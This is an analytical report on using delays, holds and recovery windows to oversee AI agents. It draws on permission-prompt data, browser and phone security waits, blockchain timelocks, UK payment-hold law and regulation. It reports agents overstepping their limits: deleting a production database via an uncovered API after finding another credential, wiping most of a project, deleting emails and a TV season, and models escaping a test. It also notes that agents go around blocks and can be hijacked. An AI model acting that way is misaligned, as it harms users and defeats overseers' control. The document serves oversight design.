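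Cursor reports that about 7% of chats with its classifier switched on include at least one interruption. Some of its large customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures can't be compared directly, because one is a share of chats and the other is a share of actions, and a chat can contain many actions. If a chat had ten actions, each with an independent 40% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block would be more than 99%. The improvement at those customers may therefore be larger than the two figures suggest, but Cursor doesn't report what share of their chats still include an interruption.

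Both companies reduce interruptions by letting the agent respond to a block. Cursor's classifier stops about 4% of the actions it reviews and returns a reason, and the agent can often find a safer method without asking the user. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. The same approach could shorten some holds. If the notice shows a deletion reaches outside the right folder, the agent can withdraw it while the manager is still reading and propose a narrower one, which would have its own wait.

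Slowness can lead users to interrupt an agent. In a sample of 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic found that 17% happened because Claude was slow, appeared stuck or was doing too much. A user who sees nothing happening during a hold may stop the whole task, so the screen should show what is waiting and for how long.

The same delay is far more noticeable in a short task. In Anthropic's data, agents worked for a median of about 45 seconds between a user's request and their next stop. Five ten-second delays would more than double that time. A ten-minute hold would lengthen a 45-minute stretch of work by less than a quarter, but fewer than one stretch in a thousand lasted that long.

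### What people pay for speed

Prices for faster service also indicate how much customers will pay to avoid waiting. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic each charge double for a fast mode, and Claude's is up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI also sells a faster service, Ultrafast, at three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times from March.

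Suppose a programmer's agent uses $20 of model time in an hour. Fast mode would cost another $20 and save up to 36 minutes, so someone who buys it values the time saved at about $33 an hour or more. At that rate, a ten-minute hold that stops all work costs about $5.50, so the eight selective holds cost about $44 and the 50 false holds about $280.

OpenAI also gives discounts to customers who can wait. According to its price list, background requests cost 30% less with a two-hour deadline and 40% less with an eight-hour deadline. OpenAI says a separate service that aims to return results within 24 hours costs half the standard price. Customers who use these services already accept much longer waits than most holds would impose, though they choose which work can wait.

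Prices reflect the cost and scarcity of computers as well as what speed is worth to customers. In February 2026, Anthropic's first fast mode cost six times the normal price for the same 2.5-fold speedup (Willison, 2026, *Claude*). The premium has since fallen sharply. People's time has hardly become less valuable, so the drop is presumably due to competition or cheaper computing.

The recommended uses of fast mode may be more informative than the prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic recommended fast mode for live debugging and other urgent work, and standard speed for long unsupervised runs. Holds also reduce usefulness least on those long runs, because nobody is waiting at the screen.

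### When waiting does the damage

For some tasks, a delay does much more harm than wasting somebody's time. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives examples such as repairing a system during an outage, identifying suspicious transactions, and helping a shopper who is about to abandon a purchase.

If a company loses $1,000 in sales for every minute its website is down, a ten-minute hold on the repair would cost $10,000. But much of the work in an outage is reading logs and looking for the cause, which a selective delay would not slow. OpenAI's engineers use the fast model to analyse failures and help prepare a fix, but they remain responsible for applying it. A company could also cut its holds to 30 seconds while an engineer is at the screen working on the outage.

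In a cyberattack, the attacker keeps working while the defender's agent waits. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July 2026 took nearly three actions a minute, so a ten-minute delay would have allowed them about 28 more actions. It makes sense to let a defensive agent take easily reversed actions immediately, such as disconnecting a laptop from the network, and to delay more drastic ones, such as erasing the laptop. Waghmare and Sufi's defaults would require approval for both, because they classify any change to access or availability as hard to recover from. A security team using their classes would have to make an exception in advance for actions such as disconnecting a laptop.

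Whether a delay helps also depends on which action it delays. If a bank's agent notices a suspicious transfer, holding the transfer protects the customer, but delaying the agent's attempt to block it helps the thief.

Delays can also make an agent miss offers that expire. If a hotel holds a price for five minutes, an agent that must wait ten minutes before booking will lose it. If the booking is refundable, the agent could book immediately within an approved budget, and the user could cancel until the refund deadline. If it isn't refundable, the harness could end the delay a minute before the offer expires, provided the user is available to check the booking.

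Longer waits can also create a backlog if people extend holds to investigate. AWS recommends monitoring the number of requests waiting for approval and setting a time limit after which a request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The safe default depends on the action. If nobody responds, it is usually safer not to make a payment, but doing nothing about a failing server may be the most harmful option.

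## Do users switch delays off?

Few AI agents have a built-in delay, so there are hardly any figures on how many people switch one off. The best evidence comes from permission prompts and from the security waits in browsers and phones. Prompts are an imperfect guide, because people have less reason to disable a delay that doesn't need an answer every time. But they have more reason to disable it when they're in a hurry, since a prompt takes a second to clear and a ten-minute delay can't be cut short unless it has a skip button.

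### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had switched off at least some permission prompts, either by using a mode that bypasses them or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which let an agent do almost anything on a computer. This figure includes people who did so only once. Users started 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode, which is a better measure of habit, although heavy users count for more in that figure.

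49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, a share that was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are much broader than they look. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is almost equivalent because a Python script can delete files too. Somebody who writes such a rule to stop prompts during routine tests may not realise how much else it permits.

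Bypassing prompts can be reasonable when an agent runs in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable, because prompts add little protection there. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that approving sandboxed actions automatically cut the number of prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the bypass sessions ran in a sandbox, so the 25% figure probably overstates the danger.

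Some users are harmed after switching off a safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. This doesn't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because we don't know how common it was among all users. In one case, a Cursor user turned off the tool's delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection might have prevented this if it had switched itself back on after the clean-up.

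### Less oversight, or a different kind?

People also let agents run without manual approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

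People may stop checking permission requests. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of 107 software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. The true figures may be higher, since people may not notice or admit their own carelessness.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving to monitoring. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The same survey offers some support for this, since about 69% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52% check the result afterwards. Also, 22.4% keep their prompts by refusing to give blanket permission.

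The rise in interruptions is weak evidence for either view. Without approval prompts, a user who would have clicked "no" has to interrupt instead, so interruptions should rise even if people watch no more closely than before. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, not to stop something dangerous. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may have been switching to the setting they had always preferred. People who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions.

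A direct test would simulate a dangerous action in automatically approved sessions and measure how many experienced users stop it in time. A 30-second hold would help these users catch actions that otherwise finish in a few seconds, but only if they are monitoring the session. If they have stopped looking, the hold will expire unnoticed, and they will see it only as something that slows their work.

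### Friction that people choose for themselves

People may weaken even a safeguard they wanted. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) studied HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on sites like Facebook by adding obstacles, such as a timer or a countdown that closes the page. Users install it voluntarily and choose how strong the obstacles should be. Among 1,240 users who made this choice at least 200 times, 73% chose no obstacle by the 200th.

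When HabitLab let people choose when it should next ask about adding an obstacle, they most often chose to have none now and be asked again on the next visit. If an agent's hold had a "skip this once" button, users might similarly skip every hold for months without ever deciding to switch the delay off, and the settings would still show it as active.

Kovacs and colleagues randomly varied how often HabitLab asked 1,108 users to choose a level. Users who had to choose on a quarter of their visits abandoned the extension at a rate about 22% lower than those who had to choose every time. Never asking did not produce a clear improvement, possibly because an occasional question reminds people that they are in control.

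### Does an explanation help?

Egelman, Molnar and colleagues, in *Please Continue to Hold*, describe an experiment from 2010 on how well people tolerate security delays. They asked 800 online workers to count how often the word "said" appeared in ten pages of *Ulysses*, for 11 cents each. Workers could cheat by submitting a number before reaching the end. One group could turn the pages freely. Everyone else had to wait ten seconds for each new page, or about 90 seconds in all, and the message on the screen varied. These are five of the eight groups:

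| Message during the wait | Explanation beforehand | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| No wait between pages | None | 12.6% |
| "Loading" | None | 26.4% |
| "Performing security scan" | None | 28.7% |
| "Performing security scan" | Documents can contain viruses, and the software checks for them | 17.5% |
| "Adjusting document width" | The same virus explanation | 24.0% |

Mentioning security did not by itself make workers tolerate the wait better. They did so only when they knew what the danger was and the message showed that the wait addressed it. Under those conditions, they did not cheat significantly more than workers who had no wait. For a held email, "Waiting until 3:10 so that you can check the price before 500 customers see it" would therefore be a much better message than "security check in progress".

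The workers in the experiment could not switch the delay off, and they did the task only once, so the results don't show whether an explanation still works after a month. In the first half of the study, 55 people began the task and submitted nothing, and Egelman and colleagues could not tell which groups those people had been in. The delay was artificial, so people will also accept a useless wait if the reason sounds convincing. Egelman and colleagues point out that makers of fake antivirus software can exploit this.

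Other research suggests that users won't wait long. In a small experiment reported in *Loading ... A Short Study into Security Delay Frustration*, Arnab and Nunez (2006) found that people would wait 5.5 seconds longer on average for a program to load if they knew it was performing a security operation. Those extra seconds would help with a short countdown but hardly matter for a ten-minute hold. *Counting the Wait* (2026) cites earlier work showing that after about 60 seconds, people often disengage or assume that the system has failed. A longer hold should therefore let the user do something else in the meantime.

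### Firefox's two-second countdown

The closest precedent for a countdown that users could disable is in the web browser Firefox, which made anyone installing an add-on wait two seconds before the "Install" button worked. In Mozilla's *Remove countdown from add-on install dialog*, a discussion that began in 2010, developers redesigning this part of the browser argued that the countdown severely harmed the experience and should be removed.

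The delay was meant to stop websites from tricking people into installing something by accident. For example, a site could persuade a visitor to press Enter and make the installation window appear just before the key went down. People need 100 to 300 milliseconds to react to something new on a screen, so without a delay they could approve an installation before they had seen the request. Several people in the discussion had misunderstood this purpose, including one who thought the delay was a way of asking "Are you sure?"

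Some users removed the wait anyway. At least two add-ons had a setting for this, and one Mozilla contributor complained that such add-ons didn't explain what kind of attack removing the wait made possible. How-To Geek's *How to Change the Length of the Add-ons Install Countdown in Firefox* explained how to turn the countdown off but advised readers not to. These examples don't show how many people removed the wait, but they do show that even a two-second delay can annoy people enough to look for a way to remove it.

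Mozilla refused to remove the countdown. Its security specialists would accept a one-second countdown, because that was long enough to prevent an accidental keystroke. A later configuration guide from the security company Tenable lists one second as the default. It advises companies to set two seconds and lock the setting so that employees can't change it.

### Keeping a delay switched on

Users are less likely to switch off a delay they seldom see. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cites a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a security warning weakened the second time they saw it and kept weakening with repetition. Attention recovers after a break, so people are more likely to look properly at a delay that appears twice a day than at one that appears every few minutes, and they have less reason to disable it.

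Google has added a wait to Android phones that users go through only once. To install apps from developers whose identity Google hasn't verified, users have to restart the phone, wait a day and confirm the change. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explains that scammers keep victims on a call and create a sense of urgency, and that the wait gives victims time to think or seek help. According to Android Authority (2026), no command skips the wait, but users can carry the permission over to a new phone.

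The wait was still unpopular. Android Authority's *Take a look* (2026) reports frustration among users and widespread opposition in its own poll, although the site's readers are probably more likely than most people to install unusual apps. Many of them may also believe that the wait protects somebody else, whereas Egelman's workers thought the scan protected their own computers. An engineer whose agent has to wait before changing a customer database may feel more like the Android users, because the customers bear most of the risk.

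The length of a delay should depend on its purpose. One second is enough to prevent an accidental keystroke, but a scam victim may need a day to talk to a relative. If a company applies the same ten-minute hold to a test database and to its customer records, its staff will conclude that the hold is arbitrary.

Urgent work needs an approved way to finish sooner. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) reports that installing apps from a computer with ADB, a developer tool, is exempt from Android's verification requirement. For an agent's actions, a second person could release the hold early. That person has no deadline and may notice what the person in a hurry has missed. This works only while requests are uncommon, because a colleague who gets 50 a day will soon approve them by habit too.

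Finally, delays should have a minimum that users can't lower on impulse. When an iPhone is away from familiar places like home or work, Stolen Device Protection requires an hour's wait for certain actions, such as changing the account password. According to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*, switching the protection off in an unfamiliar place also takes an hour, so a thief can't use that to skip the delay. The wait can end early if the phone arrives somewhere familiar.

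A company could apply the same rule to an agent by making any reduction in a hold take effect the next day. Users would still control the setting, but they couldn't shorten the hold in the middle of an urgent task. HabitLab's users chose stronger obstacles when they installed the extension than later, which suggests people set stricter limits before they want to get past them. Azure's purge protection is stricter, since nobody can shorten the wait once a customer has turned it on.

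### When nobody can skip the delay

The main objection to a fixed minimum is that people will move to tools with no protection. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic says that Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue with prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a similar problem with sandboxes. When a sandbox blocks legitimate work, the software repeatedly offers to run the command outside it, and users eventually disable the sandbox.

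Whether the objection succeeds depends on how many people leave and how much protection they lose. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 employees each use an agent that makes one serious mistake a year with a delay and two without it. If the delay has a skip button and 60 people always use it, the agents make 160 mistakes a year. If nobody can skip the delay and everybody stays, they make 100. But if people who leave switch to an unprotected alternative that makes six mistakes a year, each of them adds five. The compulsory delay then leads to more mistakes than the skippable one if more than 12 people leave.

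How many users leave will depend largely on how often the delay interrupts them. An engineer has a strong reason to find another tool after 50 false holds in one task, but little reason to switch over two justified holds a week. The evidence from Claude Code and sandboxes concerns frequent interruptions, so it is a much stronger argument against compulsory blanket delays than against compulsory selective ones.

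Users can also easily escape a minimum hold without changing tools if it exists in only one mode of a program. The restrictions in Claude Code's auto mode can be escaped this way. Auto mode ignores users' broadest allow-rules and is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. But users can leave it with a keyboard shortcut, and their old rules then apply again.

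A company can find out whether users are switching delays off by recording how often they skip a hold, ask for early release or change modes. If most users try to get past the same hold, the company should first check whether that hold is delaying harmless actions. Removing holds on harmless actions would probably keep more people protected than stopping users from changing the delay setting.

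## Where should a delay be enforced, and who can require one?

How easy a delay is to bypass depends on where it is enforced. A company can write the delay into the agent's instructions, build it into the harness, or use a service, such as an email provider or database host, that imposes one. A government or the company itself can also set a rule that whoever operates the agent must follow.

### Four places for the same delay

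Suppose a company wants to delay every email to more than 100 customers by ten minutes. The easiest way is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. The model has the whole conversation in its context, so it may detect that the user has already checked the email and doesn't need the delay.

But an instruction isn't an enforced delay, because the model can still send the email immediately. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers about the risks of the agents they were building. The developers typically relied on written rules to define what an agent should and shouldn't do. Eight were concerned that agents would break such rules, and one said the constraints "are not really constraints". The interviews didn't measure how often agents break them.

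The model can also lose the instruction when the harness condenses a long conversation, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. The harness can prevent this by repeating the instruction at every step, but the model may still not follow it.

A hold in the harness applies no matter what the model writes. Anyone who controls the harness's settings can remove it, including the agent if it has permission to edit them. The hold covers only calls that pass through that harness, so it doesn't apply if an employee uses a different agent or a script connects to the email provider directly.

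A hold imposed by the email provider can cover every agent, script and person that uses the service. The agent can't remove it unless the provider lets customers change the setting and the agent has administrator access. However, the provider has to apply the hold to every way of sending email. Railway's delay on deletions didn't cover its API, which an agent used to delete PocketOS's database. The provider also knows little about what an email is for. It can count 500 recipients, but it can't tell that the email gives a different price from the one the user asked for.

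A rule can cover every tool the company uses, but it has no effect until somebody builds the delay into a harness or a service. Whoever writes the rule also has to describe in advance which actions must wait, without seeing any of them.

| Where the delay sits | Who can remove it | Which routes it covers | Information about the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Anyone who can edit them, or the model by not following them | Any route, but only if the model complies | The whole conversation, until the harness shortens it |
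| The harness | Whoever controls its settings | Calls that pass through that harness | The user's request and the exact call |
| The service | The provider, and sometimes the customer's administrator | Every caller, if the provider includes every route | The request itself, but rarely the reason for it |
| A rule for the operator | Whoever made the rule, or an operator willing to break it | Whatever the rule describes, if somebody enforces it | None about the individual action |

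A company can combine the strengths of the harness and the service by having the provider enforce the ten-minute delay and the harness send the user's original request along with the email, so that the provider can show both in its notice. The harness should copy the user's own words rather than send the agent's summary, because an agent that misunderstood the request would repeat the mistake in its summary.

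### A two-day wait that nobody can skip

Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record kept by many computers. Holders of its COMP tokens vote on changes to these programs. A program called a timelock then blocks each approved change for a fixed time.

A change starts as a proposal from somebody with at least 25,000 votes, either their own or delegated by other holders. The proposal lists up to ten exact operations, which anyone can read. After a two-day review, voting lasts three days. The proposal passes if it has a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour. Anyone can then queue it in the timelock, which starts a two-day wait. When the wait ends, anyone can trigger the change. This has to happen within 14 days, according to cursedid0l in *Compound v2 proposal execution and timelock*.

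Voters can't skip the wait, because the timelock is the only administrator of Compound's other programs. The voting program can queue, execute or cancel a change only through the timelock. Token holders can set the wait anywhere between two and 30 days, and the two-day minimum is part of the timelock's code. OpenZeppelin, which publishes code for similar voting systems, explains that the timelock also has to hold any assets the voters control.

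A company could copy this arrangement by giving its database password to the software that runs the hold but not to the agent. The agent could then request a deletion but not carry it out. This fails if the agent finds another password, as the agent at PocketOS did.

Compound's users have little power to cancel a change they dislike. The proposer can cancel it at any time before execution, but others can do so only if the proposer's votes fall below the required level. The timelock protects users mainly by letting them withdraw their money before the change takes effect. It guarantees two days' notice, though possibly nobody will read the proposal. A company whose agent changes the terms of customers' subscriptions could similarly give them a few days to leave.

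Any change, including a repair, takes at least a week, which is a long time if a fault is costing users money. Compound therefore has a Pause Guardian, an account that can immediately switch off certain functions, including new loans. It can't switch them back on, and it can't stop users from withdrawing money or repaying loans. An emergency stop for AI agents could have similar limits, so that one person can stop the agents immediately but needs a second person's approval to restart them.

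### How UK banks hold suspicious payments

Compound delays every change, while UK banks may delay only payments they have reason to suspect. The law targets authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks somebody into sending money. According to the draft of *The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024), banks had to complete payments within maximum times, so they needed a change in the law to investigate for longer. The new power came into force on 30 October 2024. It gives banks an additional 72 hours, according to *Payments* (Blake, 2026), a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question.

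*Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, sets out how a bank can delay a payment. If a customer orders a payment on a Thursday, the bank has until the end of Friday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. An unusual payment isn't enough, because most people make one from time to time. If the bank has grounds, it can hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order, the following Wednesday. The limit counts only business days, so a weekend doesn't use up the time, whereas it can use up Railway's 48-hour window.

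The bank must also tell the customer by the end of Friday that the payment is delayed, why, and what information, if any, the bank needs. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank. Once it establishes that the payment should go ahead, it must send the money without waiting for Wednesday.

If the customer doesn't reply, the bank still has to decide whether to pay or refuse, and the ordinary conditions for refusing a payment apply. With a hold or a permission prompt, by contrast, the lack of a reply would decide the outcome.

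The bank usually doesn't know what a payment is for, so it asks. The FCA expects that banks will probably need staff whom customers can talk to in person or by phone. If an AI agent ordered the payment, the bank should question the customer rather than the agent, because a hijacked agent might confirm the order.

A bank's power to hold payments under these rules would not cover many of the mistakes that agents make. If an agent pays the wrong supplier by accident, the bank can't use the rules to hold the payment, because nobody has been dishonest. The bank could probably hold a payment by an agent that followed a fraudster's hidden instructions.

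The rules also require the bank to cover any interest or late-payment charges that the delay causes, even if it finally refuses the payment, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. This gives the bank a reason to finish its checks quickly. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out of the delay rules, but consumers, very small businesses and charities can't.

### What the payment holds have achieved

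The UK's payments regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to assess the regulator's own policies on these scams. Eight payment firms reported introducing holds or pauses for high-risk payments since 2023. Some of these pauses may have been short enough to need no new legal power. The firms didn't provide comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from the evaluation.

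The other evidence is mildly encouraging. One firm said it held more payments at first but then resolved cases faster and stopped fewer genuine payments. The ombudsman for complaints against financial firms reported relatively few complaints about delays. Delays for businesses raised more concern, because a held payment can make staff wages late.

Some firms set up specialist teams to talk to customers during a scam, which one firm described as "breaking the spell". Simply refusing the payment can be less effective, because a customer who trusts the criminal may send the money through another bank. Refusing an agent's call carries a similar risk, since the agent may try another route.

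Frontier Economics estimates that losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, between 2023 and the first year after October 2024. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that this type of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Both figures can be right because Frontier Economics dates each scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams often take a long time to realise what has happened, so many claims closed in 2025 probably concerned earlier payments.

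Even the lower figure doesn't show that holds work. On 7 October 2024, 23 days before banks gained the new power, the UK began requiring payment firms to reimburse most victims. Frontier Economics credits this requirement with at least part of the fall and didn't measure the effect of the delay law separately. The two policies may also have worked together, since a bank that has to repay a victim has a stronger reason to hold a suspicious payment.

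The FCA expects banks to record the reason for each delay, its length, the value of the payment, and whether the bank eventually completed or refused it. A company that delays its agents' actions could keep the same records, which would show what share of the delayed actions were cancelled.

### Current guidance on slowing agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the most international guidance on agents, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to build several levels of intervention, so that an operator first throttles or pauses an agent, then isolates it, and terminates it only as a last resort. They cite IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which begins by limiting the rate of tool calls and ends with an irreversible kill switch.

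Starting with a rate limit makes sense when the evidence is weak, because a rate limit does little harm if the alarm is false. It makes less sense for an agent that can do all its damage in one call. Bengio and colleagues leave the organisation using the agent to set the thresholds according to its risk tolerance and the severity of the problem.

They argue more firmly that shutdown and override mechanisms should operate outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent can't tamper with them. They report that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) made a similar recommendation about OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs should also be able to reverse its effects. If an agent deletes a volume, for example, the hosting company could be the one to restore it.

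AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives more practical advice, but about permission prompts. If the reviewer doesn't answer within a set time, the request goes to somebody else or the system uses a safe default, normally blocking the action. The guidance doesn't recommend a particular time limit. In one of its designs, the workflow pauses and sends a token to an approval application, which returns it when the reviewer decides. Only that application needs the credentials to resume the workflow, so the agent can't approve its own request.

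A long wait can also end an agent's session. On Amazon's AgentCore platform, this happens after 15 minutes if the software stops responding while it waits for a reviewer, so a developer who adds a one-hour hold has to run the wait in the background.

AWS recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision on which actions are risky, because hidden instructions could cause a language model to rate a dangerous request as safe. This is stricter than Claude Code's auto mode, where a model decides. AWS also advises against standing approvals that cover every operation of a given type, but many Claude Code users have written approval rules almost that broad.

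### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring time to intervene. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button and override or reverse its output, but it doesn't specify how much time they must have. A framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous operations. IMDA asks organisations to require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions.

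None of the EU, Chinese or Singaporean rules that Bengio and colleagues quote sets a minimum delay for agents. Their report doesn't cover all the world's laws, so a rule for one country or industry could exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation's five-second minimum for lethal force is only a proposal.

The EU's requirement for a stop button isn't yet in force either. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents may never have to meet them, because the AI Act defines high risk by intended use, such as in education or the courts. An agent that manages a company's database may fall outside the definition even if it can do a lot of damage.

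*Regulating AI Agents* also argues that the Act's oversight provisions are poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. In the PocketOS case, a stop button that met the wording of Article 14 would still have been almost useless, because the deletion took nine seconds. A regulator could interpret the ability to intervene as including enough time to do so, which would require a delay or a recovery window without specifying its length.

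### Should there be a legal minimum?

The main argument for a legal minimum is that competition discourages companies from adding delays on their own. If two companies sell similar agents and one makes customers wait ten minutes before each mass email, those customers notice the wait every time but benefit from it only when something goes wrong. A minimum that applied to every company would remove this competitive disadvantage. Some of the harm from a mistake also falls on people who didn't choose the agent, such as those who receive a mistaken email.

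The IBM interviews offer some support for this. Twelve of the 35 developers described a trade-off between safeguards and the agent's performance, ten said safeguards competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. Eleven prioritized risks that could put the company in breach of regulations, which suggests that a legal duty would get developers' attention. But Lee and colleagues asked about safeguards in general, and all the developers worked for one company.

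The main argument against a legal minimum delay is that no single length suits every action. A ten-minute minimum would add almost seven days to a task with 1,000 actions. A five-second minimum would add only about 83 minutes, but most people couldn't use the time, and companies might treat five seconds as all the law requires. Even ten minutes would do little for a company whose staff are asleep.

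A law that applied only to risky actions would have to define them. The FCA faced this problem with its guidance on payment holds, which in its first draft listed types of fraud and signs of risk. Most of the respondents who commented on the list wanted it changed or removed. They warned that it would become outdated and encourage banks to hold any payment that matched an item on it. Others wanted to keep the list because it could protect legitimate payments from delay. The FCA replaced it with general principles. Agents' actions are much more varied than bank payments, so a list of risky ones would probably become outdated even faster.

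A general minimum delay is therefore hard to justify, but a narrow one could work. A law could require hosting companies to keep deleted databases recoverable for at least several days, however the deletion is requested. The agent wouldn't have to wait, storage is fairly cheap, and a regulator could test a provider by deleting a database using each available method. The law would need an exception for personal data that a company has a duty to erase. It wouldn't help with emails and payments, which nobody can reliably reverse.

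For those actions, making somebody pay for the harm may work better than prescribing a delay. Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing laws, including those on liability and consumer protection, can already steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. In banking, for example, the UK's reimbursement rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, with the cost split equally between the sending and receiving firms. Firms could choose their own safeguards, and losses dropped most at those that previously had the highest fraud rates.

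This approach is harder to apply to agents, because several companies may have contributed to a mistake. Fifteen of the IBM developers said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their role. At PocketOS, the model, coding tool, hosting service and exposed token all contributed, and they involved four companies. A liability rule would have to set in advance how the companies share the loss, as the UK rule does for the two payment firms.

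## Which agent failures do delays catch, and which do they miss?

Even a delay that nobody can bypass helps with only some mistakes. It can give a company time to recover a deleted database, for example, but it does almost nothing about a wrong sales forecast that looks right.

### Four tests for a failure

Whether a delay would catch a particular failure depends on whether there is a distinct moment to delay, the error shows during the wait, a person or system is looking, and the harm is still reversible when they find the error.

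A delay can catch a mistaken mass email because the harness can hold the call that sends it. If an agent's replies to customers become slightly ruder every week, a delay can miss the problem, since no single reply stands out as the one to hold.

A reviewer may find an error in the notice, or the error may show when something stops working, such as a payroll program that can't use its encryption key. A wait of ten minutes or even ten days doesn't help if the error takes months to show.

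The person watching also needs a way to stop the action. Summer Yue was watching her inbox but couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

Whether anyone can reverse an agent's action depends on what the agent did and where. Partnership on AI describes actions taken through another company's service as conditionally reversible, because the agent's owner can undo them only if that service allows it.

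A delay has to pass all four tests to catch a failure, so making it longer helps only when the problem is too little time. The table below applies the tests to nine kinds of failure. It leaves out whether anyone is looking, because that depends on the company rather than on the failure.

| Failure | Distinct moment to delay? | Does the error show in time? | Still reversible? | Delay that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
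| Mass deletion | Yes | Usually, because something goes missing | Yes, if the system only hides the data at first | Grace period, plus a limit on deletions |
| Runaway loop | Yes, at every repeat | Yes, in the number of repeats | Later repeats are preventable | Rate limit with an alarm |
| Mistaken bulk message | Yes | Yes, if the notice has the full text and recipients | Only before sending | Hold, then slow release |
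| Large payment | Yes | Often, if the notice has the payee, amount and reason | Often only before the money leaves | Hold |
| Leaked data | Sometimes | Rarely, unless a program scans for it | No, once an outsider has a copy | Hold on messages to new recipients |
| Plausible but wrong work | Yes, at delivery | Rarely | The file is, but decisions based on it may not be | Very little |
| Slow drift over many small steps | No | Only in the total | Partly | Cap on the running total |
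| Harm done by reading | Yes, but there are too many reads to hold | Rarely | No | Limit on how much the agent reads |
| Action through a route the delay doesn't cover | No | Depends on the action | Depends on the action | None until the delay covers the route |

Delays are well suited to catching mass deletions, loops, bulk messages and large payments because software can recognise these actions without understanding the task. For example, it can count 7,000 deletions or 500 recipients, or read the amount of a payment.

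Leaks are harder to recognise. If an agent pastes a password into a public bug report, a program could search the report during a hold for anything in the format of a password. Once the report is public, the company has to change the password because somebody may have copied it. If the agent leaks a customer's medical history instead, the company can't replace it as it would a password.

Delays usually miss work that is plausible but wrong. Vanlightly points out that an agent's results can have the right structure and pass automated checks but still be badly wrong in content. If an agent uses last year's exchange rate in a sales forecast, a manager could study the forecast for a day without noticing. The company can correct the file later, but by then it may have ordered too much stock. The delay would be more useful if a second model used it to recalculate the forecast from the original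 data.

Delays can miss slow drift because each step looks harmless on its own. An agent that edits a shop's product descriptions might make them sound slightly better every week until they are misleading. If each edit were held for review, the manager would see only one changed phrase at a time. Comparing today's descriptions with those from three months ago would reveal the problem much more clearly.

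An agent can do irreversible harm just by reading a file. While looking for a contract, it might open a personnel folder and read staff medical records, which then remain in its conversation and the harness's logs. Blocking access to the folder protects the records better than any delay. A file can also contain instructions that hijack the agent. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that language models have in effect turned text files into programs, since an agent may carry out what it reads.

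A delay that would otherwise work fails when the agent acts through a route the delay doesn't cover. For example, the agent at PocketOS deleted a database through an API that had no recovery window.

### The lost season of *The Challenge*

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The allegation came from unnamed sources, who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server (Gil, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, 2026). The show was about five weeks from its 22 November premiere, and the broadcaster, TV4, postponed it to 2027. Aftonbladet also reported that the deletion wiped out hundreds of days of work (Euronews, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season*, 2026).

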